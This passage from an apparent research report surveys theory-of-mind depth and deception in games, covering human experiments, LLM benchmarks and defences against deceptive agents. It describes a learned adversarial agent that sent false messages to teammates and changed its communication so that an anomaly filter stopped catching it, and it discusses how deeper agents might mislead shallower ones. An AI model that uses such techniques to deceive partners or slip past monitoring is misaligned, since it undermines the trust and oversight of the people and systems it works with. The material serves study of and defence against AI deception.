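The fixed rule does better in all three cases because whoever chose the figure of 0.4 knew how much the senders could give up. Against a sender that insisted on keeping 0.7, the same rule would prevent every deal. Instead of such a figure, the ℵ-mechanism needs an accurate model of how every ordinary type behaves.

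### Checking messages against actions

Agents that exchange messages can compare a partner's reports with its actions. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, tested this with a team of software agents that had to cover as much of a grid as possible. The agents shared their observations, and a self-interested agent on the same channel had learned to send false ones.

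Each defended agent works out what it would do in the sender's place if the message were true. If the sender does something the agent estimates to be much worse, the agent counts the action as inconsistent with the message. Trust starts at 100% and rises or falls as the record grows, and the agent ignores messages from partners it distrusts.

This check on actions worked about as well as a filter trained to recognise unusual messages. The team then trained for another 6 million steps alongside the self-interested agent, and this changed how its members communicated. The filter became ineffective, but the check on actions worked as well as before. Piazza and Behzadan also found that most of the harm came from the self-interested agent's lies rather than its presence. When it sent true messages, the team performed about as well as when it sent none.

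The defended agents wrongly distrusted honest partners more often than they wrongly trusted the self-interested one. This may be partly because three honest agents faced a single adversary and so had more chances to misjudge each other. A more basic limitation is that each agent must know how an honest partner would act. Here it could use its own policy, because all the honest agents had the same one. The check would also miss a liar that behaved as though its lies were true, although such a liar would give up some of its gains.

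Another 2023 study by Piazza and colleagues, as Alon and colleagues summarise it, found that deceivers thrive when their victims play a fixed strategy, learn in a biased way or act irrationally. The study assumed that victims could use theory of mind to tell deceptive from honest behaviour, which the victims of a deeper agent cannot do. Theory of mind is therefore least useful as a defence against deeper agents, the deceivers this report is mainly about.

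An agent might instead learn from examples what deception looks like. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Avalon, a party game in which two of the five players secretly sabotage the group. The training examples included reasoning about what each strong suspect wanted the investigator to believe. The best version named exactly the two saboteurs in 18 of 25 new games, up from 12 before training. The much larger Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18.

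The improvement carried over only partly to games between people, which had six players and extra roles. The trained model was right in 7 of 20 of these games, compared with 4 before training, or 8 before training with a different prompt. This approach also requires examples in which somebody has already identified the deceivers, and a victim facing an unfamiliar kind of deceiver has none.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *A ToM inspired agenda for AI safety research*, conjectures that defenders have an advantage because recognising hostile intent is easier than keeping up a deception, and calls for experiments to test this. The ℵ-mechanism's false alarms suggest that recognition is hard when innocent partners behave much like deceivers. These defences are also difficult to compare because researchers have tested them in very different settings. Piazza (2026), in *Deception and Deception Mitigation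 in Multi-Agent Systems*, writes that the field still lacks a comprehensive framework for analysing deceptive agents.

### What is left of the case for inevitable manipulation

In the ultimatum game, a DoM(0) receiver can detect that something is wrong without modelling a DoM(1) sender, and at some settings it earns more as a result. This contradicts the last of the four premises behind the case for inevitable manipulation, which is that a shallower agent can neither detect manipulation nor protect itself.

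The other premises still hold. The receiver still cannot represent the sender's reasoning. The sender can still simulate the receiver, which is why the threat deters it, and can still make the receiver believe that the sender is random. The defence reduces what the sender gains from deception more reliably than it prevents the false belief.

With this protection, the receiver earns less from honest partners and sometimes destroys a deal worth having. It also has to choose δ and ω before it knows whom it will meet, and the settings that worked best against one sender were not the best against the others. It can estimate how often it will raise a false alarm by simulating the types it knows, but not how many deceivers it will miss, because it has no model of a deceiver to simulate. Alon and colleagues expect the mechanism to work similarly against deceivers at DoM(2) and above in the ultimatum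 game, but they leave that test to future work.

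## Experiments with people

Researchers can set a simulated agent's depth, but they have to infer a person's depth from what the person does. They usually work out how a player of each depth would act in a game, let people play it, and see which depth best predicts each person's choices. The estimate depends partly on the game, because the same person may reason more deeply in one game than in another.

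### How deep people go

The cognitive hierarchy's average of 1.5 steps of thinking comes mainly from games that people play only once. People can follow much deeper nesting when a story lays it out. Adults who read such stories score much better than chance on questions about fourth-order beliefs, as Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge point out in *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*. People may therefore play shallowly because they see no need to think further rather than because they can't.

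Three-turn games test whether people use second-order theory of mind when it would help them. In an invented example, Ann and Bob divide 5 points. Ann can stop the game and take 3. If she continues, Bob can stop it, which leaves her 2. If he continues too, Ann chooses between 1 point and 4. She would take 4. If Bob realises this, he will stop and keep 3, so Ann should stop first. But if Bob is short-sighted and notices only that Ann might take 1 and leave him 4, he will continue, and Ann can get 4. To choose well, she has to consider what Bob thinks she will do.

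In early experiments with such games, most people began by treating their opponent as short-sighted and were slow to change their minds. Goodie, Doshi and Young (2012), in *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games*, made the games simpler and fully competitive, so that one player's gain was the other's loss. In four experiments, students then often assumed from the start that their opponent was looking ahead. They frequently did so even when the opponent was short-sighted, and this over-attribution led them to choose badly. In the example, Ann would take 3 when she could have had 4.

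In *Stepwise training supports strategic second-order theory of mind in turn-taking games*, Verbrugge, Meijering and colleagues (2018) tried three kinds of help with three-turn games. These were stepwise training that began with one-person games and built up to games that required second-order reasoning, a requirement to predict the opponent's next move before choosing one's own, and a realistic picture of the game. The researchers tested all eight combinations, and only the stepwise training improved people's decisions and their models of the opponent.

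In repeated games, people can learn how deeply an opponent reasons. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, studied 553 people playing variants of repeated rock-paper-scissors against each other or against programs. They analysed the choices with the CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment) model. In this model, a player tracks the opponent's recent throws, works out what an opponent at each level of reasoning would throw next, and revises the probability of each level after every round. The player then chooses the best response to the predicted throw.

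The programs played at level 0, 1 or 2 for blocks of 40 rounds. Level 0 tends to repeat its recent throws, and each deeper level tries to beat the one below it. Participants did not know whether they were facing a new opponent in each block. Even so, about 80% adapted to all three levels. Among the 86 people whose scores Buergi and colleagues analysed, wins exceeded losses against every level, but each extra level reduced the lead by about 0.06 per round, or 2.4 over a block.

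A player has to reach level 3 to beat level 2 consistently, and the model assigned 79% of participants a maximum of level 3. Level 3 corresponds to second-order theory of mind on the Groningen scale, well above the average in one-off games. Participants' true limit could be higher, because no program went beyond level 2, so they had nothing to gain by going beyond level 3.

People also seem to go deeper than the 1.5-step average in the Mod game, a relative of rock-paper-scissors played with the numbers 1 to 24. Each player picks a number and scores a point for every other player whose number is exactly one lower, with 1 counting as one above 24. In experiments by Seth Frey and Robert Goldstone, groups played 100 rounds, and players usually picked a number between 0 and 4 above their own previous choice.

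To interpret this pattern, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated groups of five agents in which every agent used the same order of theory of mind (*Theory of mind in the Mod game*). Zero-order agents typically moved up by 1 each round, first-order agents by 1 or 2, second-order agents by up to 3, and third-order agents by up to 4. People's choices looked more like those of the second- and third-order groups than those of the lower-order groups. But people's choices also varied more than any simulated group's, and a group that mixed several orders might produce the same pattern, so the comparison does not establish how deeply any one person reasoned.

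### Facing opponents of different depth

An opponent with deeper theory of mind might beat people, mislead them, or prompt them to think harder. De Weerd and colleagues tested 27 students in Colored Trails, the negotiation game with hidden goals. Each student played eight games each against a zero-order, a first-order and a second-order agent. The students knew they were negotiating with a computer, but not that its depth would change. Each game allowed at most six offers, and the agents carried nothing over from one game to the next. The three students with the highest scores won €15, €10 and €5.

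The students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agents and 50 points less than the first-order agents. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the second-order agents. Moving from first to second order therefore didn't increase the agents' advantage over people, although in the simulations it had given them an advantage over first-order agents. The simulated first- and second-order agents, unlike the students, did not outscore zero-order partners.

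The second-order agents may have lost their advantage because the students adapted. To estimate how deeply the students reasoned, the researchers had a third-order agent observe their offers and judge which order of reasoning each one resembled. The offers resembled second-order reasoning significantly more when the partner was a second-order agent, while their resemblance to zero-order and first-order reasoning did not change. Deals with second-order agents also tended to come closer to the point where neither side can gain without the other losing.

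De Weerd and colleagues conclude that second-order partners encouraged the students to use second-order theory of mind. This is plausible, but each type of agent was paired with a different set of eight boards, which may have led to different kinds of offers. The students could also have responded to demanding offers in kind. Students whose reasoning looked second-order opened with offers that favoured themselves, as second-order agents tend to do. The researchers did not measure whether the agents gave the students false beliefs about their goals.

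Veltman and colleagues gave people more help in a two-player Mod game. Their 16 students read about theory of mind beforehand, and the screen showed the opponent's theory-of-mind order, except when the opponent switched orders at random from round to round. Each student played two blocks of 20 rounds against each opponent. A player who chose at random would score slightly less than one point per block.

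| Opponent | Student's median score out of 20 | Agent's median score out of 20 | Student's average response time | Strategies that best described the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 16 | 0 | 3.7 seconds | Second-order (26%), first-order (22%) |
| Second-order | 5 | 3 | 5.7 seconds | First- to third-order |
| Third-order | 3 | 2 | 6.7 seconds | Third-order (23%), fourth-order (21%) |
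| Random order each round | 1 | 1 | 4.8 seconds | Rules that react to the previous round |

The students scored much lower against deeper opponents, but those opponents did not outscore them. This was possible because the Mod game is not zero-sum, and in most rounds against the deeper agents nobody scored. Against the switching agent, the students scored about as well as they would have by choosing at random, and the agent scored no better. In this game, being hard to predict protected a player just as well as reasoning deeply did.

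Veltman and colleagues conclude that people used up to fourth-order theory of mind and scored higher as a result. The evidence for fourth-order reasoning is thin. A 21% share of 16 students is three or four people, and an even split among the eight strategies compared would have given each 12.5%. The higher scores are also unsurprising, because a fourth-order player can predict a third-order agent, so students who often beat that agent were likely to fit the fourth-order description. They outscored other students against the same opponent, but this does not show that deeper reasoning would help against opponents in general.

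The students may not have needed to think about the first-order agent's mind. Once the agent's first-order predictions have failed repeatedly, it goes back to choosing the number one above the student's last choice. If the student last played 10, the agent plays 11, so the student can win with 12. A student who noticed this pattern could keep winning by adding 2 each time. All 16 students moved up by 2 more often than by any other amount against this agent.

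Veltman and colleagues included such a habit among their eight strategies, and it fitted the students poorly. But their version assumed that a student who departed from the habit was equally likely to pick any of the other 23 numbers. Students who departed from it usually picked a number close to their own or the agent's last one, which made the theory of mind strategies fit better. Veltman and colleagues did not test a version of the habit that allowed for small slips, which might also have fitted well.

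People's beliefs about what they are facing can matter as much as the opponent's depth. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), 26 people played the same two-choice game under two descriptions. In one, they played hide and seek, looking for a hider behind a wall or a tree, with other participants in the room so that they seemed to be playing each other. In the other, they chose between two slot machines in a casino. The real opponent was always a program, either a random sequence that favoured one option 65% of the time or a 0-ToM, 1-ToM or 2-ToM agent. People made 60 choices against each opponent, with 1.3 seconds for each choice.

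In games of 60 choices, participants made on average 1.8 more right choices than wrong ones in hide and seek, and 1.3 more wrong than right in the casino. Both differences were statistically significant but small. In hide and seek, people beat every opponent except the 2-ToM agent, with which they broke even. In the casino, they lost to the 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents and broke even with the 0-ToM agent.

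People's choices also suggested that they reasoned differently in hide and seek than in the casino. In hide and seek, a 2-ToM model fitted the most people, about twice as many as a 1-ToM model, and a 3-ToM model fitted almost nobody. In the casino, people seemed to follow simpler rules, such as repeating a choice that had just won. Afterwards, most participants said they had tried to adapt to their opponent in hide and seek but had looked for patterns over time in the casino.

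Every participant played hide and seek first, but fatigue or boredom alone does not seem to explain why they did worse in the casino, because they did equally well under both descriptions against the biased random sequence. The descriptions also differed in more than the apparent involvement of another person, since few people expect a slot machine to respond to their choices. Devaine and colleagues concede that a warning about a hidden rule might have helped.

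The casino players wrongly believed that nobody was responding to their choices, which probably contributed to their losses. The researchers had created this belief, so the agents profited from it without misleading anyone. In hide and seek and the Mod game, the agents also won points by predicting what people would do rather than by deceiving them.

### Lying to one another

In 2025, Top, de Weerd and colleagues added announcements to the Mod game to study lying directly (*Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*). Before each round, one of the two players announces a number, and then both choose. If the announcer plays that number and the listener plays the next one up, the listener scores. The players swap roles every round, so an honest pair can score a point each round and split the points equally.

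An announcer can also lie. If Ann announces 7 and expects Bob to play 8, she can score by playing 9. If Bob foresees this, he plays 10, and if Ann foresees that, she plays 11. The distance between the announcement and a player's choice is therefore a rough measure of depth. Playing 7 requires no theory of mind, playing 9 suggests first-order reasoning, and playing 11 suggests second-order reasoning.

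Twenty-one students each played 20 rounds with each of two other students and 20 with a program. Announcers kept their word in 26% of rounds with other students and 30% of rounds with the program. Every pair of students had stopped cooperating by the third round. Pairs of students scored in 16% of rounds, compared with about 4% for random play and 100% for full cooperation. Announcers' choices peaked at 0, 2 and 4 above the announced number, with each peak lower than the last. Players rarely seemed to reason beyond second order.

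The payoffs help explain why honesty collapsed. Listeners played one above the announcement in about 28% of rounds and one below it in fewer than 4%. If their choices did not depend on what the announcer actually played, an announcer who went two above the announcement would have scored in about 28% of rounds, and an honest one in fewer than 4%. Honesty benefits the announcer only if the other player returns the favour in the next round. Students also had little reason to build trust, because each received €10 regardless of points. In questionnaires, 18 of the 21 used competitive language, and only three recognised that both players could gain by cooperating.

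A false announcement isn't necessarily misleading. After several rounds, both players may expect the announced number to be false and use it only as a starting point for outguessing each other. Top and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily separate such play from deception. The study also can't show whether deeper players lie better, because the researchers inferred depth from the same choices they counted as lies. The best choice against a trusting listener is two above the announcement, which takes only first-order reasoning, and going four above would score nothing.

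Economists have studied lies in sender-receiver games, where only one player knows the truth. Suppose a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and reports a number to a receiver. The receiver earns most by choosing the true number, but the sender wants the receiver to choose the number one higher than the true one. If the true number is 3, a level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe the report, so the sender says 4. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts 1, so a level-2 sender says 5.

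Against a receiver who believes the report, the level-2 sender does worse than the level-1 sender, because the receiver chooses 5 when the sender wanted 4. Senders who reason more deeply tell bigger lies, but a bigger lie works better only if the receiver discounts it by the right amount. The reports are still informative, because a receiver who knows how much a sender exaggerates can usually work out the truth. The receiver can't do this near the top of the scale, where a level-2 sender reports 5 whether the true number is 3, 4 or 5.

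Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found that senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied more on their messages, than equilibrium predicts. Low levels of reasoning among senders and receivers could explain both results. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tracked senders' eyes while they played a similar game. The payoffs that senders looked at fitted a level-k model, and senders' pupils widened more the more deceptive their messages were. The researchers calculated that receivers could have earned 16% to 21% more if they could have used the eye data as well as the messages.

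These experiments support level-k reasoning as an explanation of how people lie. The eye data are particularly useful because they give evidence of a sender's reasoning apart from the message. But they do not show that deeper senders mislead receivers more successfully, since a sender's success depends on how much the receiver discounts the message, and both players may be wrong about each other.

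*Designing and Detecting Lies by Reasoning About Other Agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2023) gives good evidence that people take the listener's beliefs into account when they lie. It models liars who estimate how likely a listener is to catch each possible lie, and listeners who consider how a liar would choose. Participants made their lies more or less extreme depending on the players' goals and on what was likely to be true. They also tailored lies to a listener whose beliefs differed from their own, which they could not have done by considering only what they themselves would believe. Modelling a listener in this way does not require the liar to reason more deeply than the listener.

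Evidence from children comes closer to linking depth with skill at lying, because the children also took a separate test of theory of mind. Top and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Talwar, Gordon and Lee in which children who failed to understand second-order false beliefs also failed to keep up a lie. Keeping up a lie is harder than telling it, because later answers have to fit it. The link could partly reflect general development, since older children tend to be better at many kinds of reasoning. Adult liars may not need much depth to succeed, because people are seldom better than chance at detecting lies.

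### Inferring depth from choices

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2012) tested whether an estimate of someone's depth in one game predicts how that person plays others. They estimated people's levels in two families of games. The levels were fairly consistent across games in one family but virtually uncorrelated across games in the other, where even the ranking of people from shallow to deep changed from game to game. Direct measures of strategic intelligence generally did not predict people's levels in either family. The researchers suggest that level-k reasoning is one of many rules of thumb, and that only some games prompt people to use it.

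Devaine and colleagues also gave their participants seven other tests, including standard tests of theory of mind, empathy and working memory, but the results did not predict success at hide and seek. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a good score in a game as evidence of general skill at understanding minds.

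An estimate of depth also depends on what the researcher counts as zero-order play. The Mod game's circular layout encourages people to think about how far an opponent moves rather than which number the opponent picks. Veltman and colleagues note that a zero-order player who learns the usual size of these moves would look like a first-order player who thinks about the numbers. Some of their students' apparent depth may therefore come from how the screen presented the game.

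Games with few options cause a different problem, because players at several depths often make the same choice. De Weerd, Diepgrond and Verbrugge (2018), in *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents*, found that many children and adults appeared to use theory of mind in matching pennies, where each player has two options, but their models often classified players as only reacting to the previous round. The Mod game's 24 options make strategies easier to tell apart.

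More rounds also make it easier to identify a player's depth. When Yoshida and colleagues simulated stag hunts between agents whose depth they knew, their method needed about 60 moves to identify the right depth. But people may change strategy during a long game, as the participants in CHASE did when they adapted to their opponents, and then a single fixed depth can't summarise their play.

Even unlimited data may not distinguish a person's depth of reasoning from their preferences. Yoshida and colleagues show that an agent that cares about its partner's payoff can behave exactly like a selfish agent that reasons more deeply. A hunter who goes after the stag may have reasoned that the partner will do the same, or may want the partner to do well. In Colored Trails, a student who makes a generous offer may likewise be strategic or kind. Purely competitive games reduce this ambiguity, but they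 leave out the trust that many real deceptions exploit.

The experiments that control an opponent's depth mostly measure how well people predict or bargain with that opponent, while the experiments on lying mostly control neither player's depth. To test whether depth helps people deceive, researchers would have to vary the liar's and the target's depth separately. They could give stepwise training to some liars and some targets, pair trained and untrained players in every combination, and ask each target what he believes before he acts. A liar's higher score would then count as evidence of deception only if the target's stated belief was false and led him to make the choice the liar wanted.

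## How deeply language models reason about other players

Large language models learn to predict text, and the most capable ones can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Whether one model could mislead another by reasoning at greater depth depends first on how deeply each can reason about other players. Researchers have tested this by asking models about nested beliefs in stories, having them play games in which each depth calls for a different move, and having them interact with the same partner over many rounds.

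A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A story contains all the evidence, and the question specifies whose beliefs about whose beliefs to consider. In a game, the model usually has to decide how deeply its opponent is thinking and choose a good move based on that. With a real partner, it also has to work out which of the partner's words and actions reveal what the partner wants, and remember them.

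### Nested beliefs in stories

Hi-ToM, one of the harder sets of test stories, includes questions about fourth-order beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a question can be much easier than it looks. If all four saw the cake's last move and knew that the others saw it too, the answer is the cake's actual location.

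They therefore count how many separate events a question depends on. Suppose Amy and Ben see the cake in the cupboard, Ben leaves, and Amy then sees somebody move it to the fridge. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" has an effective order of two, because Amy's own belief depends on seeing the cake moved, while her belief about Ben's belief depends on their both seeing it in the cupboard. If Ben had stayed, both beliefs would depend on the move, and the effective order would be one.

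By this measure, only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions really are fourth-order, and their average order is about two. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the object's actual location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. A high score on Hi-ToM is therefore weak evidence of deep reasoning.

You et al. wrote 1,000 new questions in which every added name depends on a separate event. Without extended thinking, four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 74% accuracy on first-order questions, 45% on second-order, 44% on third-order and 20% on fourth-order. With extended thinking, they averaged about 60% on fourth-order questions and 58% on fifth-order. In a small pilot, people answered only about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, but they weren't allowed to reread the stories, so the test also measured their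 memory.

The models seem to have more trouble following the chain of beliefs than understanding the events. Two smaller models often stopped partway through the chain. At fourth order, 75% of one model's wrong answers and 50% of the other's would have been correct for a question with fewer nested beliefs. When the four larger models only had to record who saw what, and a conventional program worked out the nested beliefs from those records, accuracy with extended thinking rose to 83% at fourth order and 86% at fifth.

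Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found that more thinking made some older models worse. OpenAI's o3 answered 84% of Hi-ToM questions correctly at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1 made most of its errors in answers of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But Gong and colleagues limited answers, where they could, to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, so the model may have got some of these questions wrong because it reached the limit before finishing. Consistent with this, one small model's score rose from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

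In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new versions of simple theory of mind tests that models could not have memorised. Reasoning models coped better with changes in wording. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, and see no sign of a new kind of theory of mind.

### Choosing a depth and using it

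Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that story tests leave out half of theory of mind. An agent has to decide whether to think about another mind at all, and how deeply, before working out what the other agent believes. It can therefore go wrong by thinking too deeply, by not thinking deeply enough, or by reasoning badly at the right depth.

When asked only what order of theory of mind each of 100 Hi-ToM questions required, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time, or 100% if it could reason first. It did just as well without seeing the stories. In an earlier study, its predecessor GPT-4 had answered only 59% of Hi-ToM questions correctly. The wording of a question shows what order it requires, so the remaining difficulty is mostly logic.

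In ordinary life, people have to judge for themselves how deeply to reason about someone else. When a friend doesn't wave back, for example, the hard part is deciding whether there is anything to explain. Wagner and colleagues call for tests in which the model takes part in the interaction and its partners vary in how deeply they reason. They also want researchers to measure a model's choice of depth separately, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed at choosing a depth or at reasoning at that depth.

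### Games with a different move for every depth

Most estimates of a model's depth come from matching its choices to level-k predictions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) summarises work by Kader and Lee in which models trained to reason took about three steps in guessing games similar to the beauty contest, while people took fewer than two. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a beauty contest experiment in which leading models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. A guess of 18 lies between levels 2 and 3, but it isn't necessarily a good guess. In a large group of people who average 37, the winning number would be about 25, so a level-2 player's guess of 22 would be closer.

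Teo's own experiment, on six sizes of an older model called Qwen 2.5, shows how hard it is to infer depth of reasoning from a guess. Larger versions mostly guessed lower, which suggests more steps of reasoning, but the largest guessed 44.4 almost every time. In the level-k model, that guess lies between levels 0 and 1. It is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, the highest guess left after two rounds of ruling out numbers that cannot win, so the largest version may have taken two steps of elimination instead.

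The models' training data probably also covers these games, since the beauty contest appears in decades of published research. Zhang and Sarkar therefore changed the games. In the original 11–20 game, each of two players asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19 and a level-2 player for 18. In the modified version, amounts run from 50 to 70 and the largest bonus goes to a player who asks for exactly two less than the other, so a model that repeats the published strategy gives the wrong answer.

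A new game for five players in a ring is designed to give each depth of reasoning its own move, unlike rock-paper-scissors, where the moves repeat every three levels. The best moves from level 0 to level 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model can't find these just by subtracting the same number each time.

The researchers tested four models at depths from 1 to 10. In half of the comparison they described the opponent's level to the models, and in the other half they gave the models 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models made the right move, with the least noisy past moves. In the all-pay auction, both bidders pay what they bid. The Nash demand game is a form of bargaining.

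| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told the level | Other three models, told the level | All four models, given past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49% | 84–88% | 1–3% |

When given the opponent's level, three of the models usually made the right move even at depths that people rarely reach, although one of them, Gemma 4, tended to fail at depths 9 and 10. This supports the argument in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) that computing budget, context length and training data limit how deeply a model reasons, whereas working memory limits how deeply a person does.

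Sonnet's lower scores don't show that it reasons less deeply. It was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time, and its individual best responses were correct. Above depth 4, it underestimated its opponent's depth by one level and so stopped one step early. Depth 4 is also where the researchers switched from describing the opponent's reasoning in words to giving its level as a number. Sonnet may have counted levels from a different starting point, which also varies among researchers.

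Accuracy fell sharply in some games when the models had to infer the level from past moves. This looks like the failure Wagner and colleagues describe, in which a model can reason at a given depth but can't choose the right depth, but the scoring exaggerates it. In the Nash demand game, each player demands between 1 and 20, and both receive their demands if the total is at most 20. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand receives 80% of it and the other receives nothing.

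A level-5 opponent in this game should demand 15, so 14 counts as the correct answer. But the past moves contain deliberate noise, and by Zhang and Sarkar's formula this opponent demands 15 only about half the time and usually asks for less otherwise. A demand of 14 then earns about 5.5 on average and a demand of 12 about 8.4, so a model that made the most profitable demand would score zero for depth. The models did well in the modified 11–20 game, where a level-5 opponent chooses the expected number more than 90% of the time.

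The models made one clear mistake in choosing how deeply to reason. Against a level-0 opponent, whose move calls for a single best response, they correctly identified the opponent's move but then reasoned several steps too far. This resembles over-attribution, except that the models' stated beliefs about the opponent were right.

### Opponents whose depth researchers control

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 2,099 model players and 251 people play repeated games against programs. In the inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models and people played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's habits and accounted for how its own choices affected what the employee expected.

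| Player | Average payoff per round | With a request to predict the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Without the request for predictions, GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds and hardly ever changed its choice. The request gave it no information about the employer, so it seems that GPT-4.1 could already model its opponent but didn't do so unprompted. A fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also earned much more when the researchers asked for predictions, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so better prediction can't be the whole explanation. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the request may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

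Sohail and colleagues also used the rock-paper-scissors programs from Buergi and colleagues' study, which play at level 0, 1 or 2. They replaced the names of the throws with the letters J, Q and Z, because models tend to favour some of the usual names. GPT-5 outscored people and DeepSeek against every program. It was the only player whose score rose with its opponent's level, by about 0.06 points per round for each extra level, while people's scores fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23.

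According to the CHASE model, GPT-5 usually played one level above its opponent, whichever program it faced. DeepSeek and the human participants did this reliably only against level 0. But GPT-5 could see the last ten rounds each time it chose, while people had to remember them and decide within three seconds. GPT-5's true limit could be higher than level 3, as could that of the people in Buergi and colleagues' study. The estimates are also uncertain. CHASE found no dominant belief about the opponent's level in 45% of rounds, and players who matched their opponent's depth more often did not score significantly higher.

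The researchers collected the models' choices between August and October 2025, and newer models may do better. The study gives good evidence that a language model can adjust its play to opponents who reason at different depths, but it doesn't show how.

### Keeping track of a partner

Long interactions with other models give less encouraging results. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play poker against each other for up to 100 hands per session. They ran 20 sessions, five for each combination of having or lacking a file for notes and having or lacking advice on poker strategy. Another copy of Claude then graded the notes on this scale:

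| Level | What the notes contain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about a particular opponent | |
| 1 | A frequency | "Folds 30% of the time" |
| 2 | A character trait | "Cautious" |
| 3 | A conditional prediction | "If he checks now, his hand is weak" |
| 4 | A plan based on a prediction | "Raise more, because he folds" |
| 5 | The opponent's model of the player | "He thinks I never bluff" |

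Players with a file for notes reached at least level 3 in nearly every session, and individual players often reached level 5, sometimes within 20 hands. Players without a file scored zero in all ten of their sessions. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour that resembles theory of mind. But they graded the notes, which players without a file were forbidden to write, so a score of zero doesn't show that those players weren't thinking about their opponents.

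Differences in play are better evidence, because every player had to make moves. Lin and Hou compared each player's first decision in a hand with a simple chart of cautious, textbook play. Players who had notes and strategy advice followed the chart 67% of the time, compared with 79% for players who had only the advice. Lin and Hou take this as a sign that players with notes were exploiting their opponents' weaknesses. But the chart suits larger tables, and good players enter more pots when only three people are playing, so departing from it could be an improvement or a mistake.

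The notes were not very accurate. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55% pointed in the right direction, which is no better than chance in a sample of that size, though more emphatic descriptions tended to be about players who behaved more unusually. Since all three players were the same model, there may have been few stable differences between them to discover.

A note about what an opponent thinks does not necessarily affect the next decision. After first describing an opponent, players changed their behaviour towards it about twice as much as players without notes did between arbitrary points in a session. This suggests that the notes had some effect, but one of Lin and Hou's statistical tests found no significant change. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that smaller models' stated beliefs, desires and intentions in the beauty contest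 were often inconsistent with one another, which led to poor guesses.

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models' understanding of a negotiating partner against a known answer. Models from two families held 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts. Each contract had five issues, and each side had a private table of how many points every outcome was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same thing.

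The negotiators reached agreement 96% of the time, but in 77% of deals they failed to choose the outcome both sides wanted on the shared issue. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both would have failed about as often (75%). The transcripts read well, so a person who saw only the conversation would not have noticed these failures.

Li and colleagues then asked a single model 2,880 sets of questions about the finished transcripts, changing one detail at a time. When it answered as one of the negotiators, it identified the partner's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They also had it read the transcripts as an outsider with its own points table. It named the right priority 67% of the time when its table matched the partner's and 52% when its table was the inverse. The evidence about the partner was the same in both cases, so the model was partly projecting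 its own interests onto the partner. Changing the tone of the partner's messages made a difference of only 5 percentage points, and describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference.

The model did better on a nominally deeper question, which asked what the partner believed the negotiator's top priority to be. Its answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track the conversation better than they track the other player's mental state.

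A deceiver has to predict another agent's beliefs, including false ones. But the same model answered for both sides, so it only had to guess what it would conclude itself from the same transcript. Predicting a model that interprets the evidence differently could be much harder.

### Levels that do not compare

A player can make good moves without modelling anybody's mind. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes a program that learned Colored Trails from records of human games. It used only statistical patterns, yet negotiated about as well as agents with explicit theory of mind of up to second order. A language model is trained on far more data about people's behaviour, so it may sometimes make the move that deep reasoning would produce without doing that reasoning. This is less likely in new games, but a model can still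 learn an opponent's pattern during play.

Even if we accept the researchers' estimates, the levels don't mean the same thing in each study. The table converts the highest level tested in each study to an order on the Groningen scale.

| Study | Highest level on the study's own scale | Approximate Groningen order |
|---|---|---|
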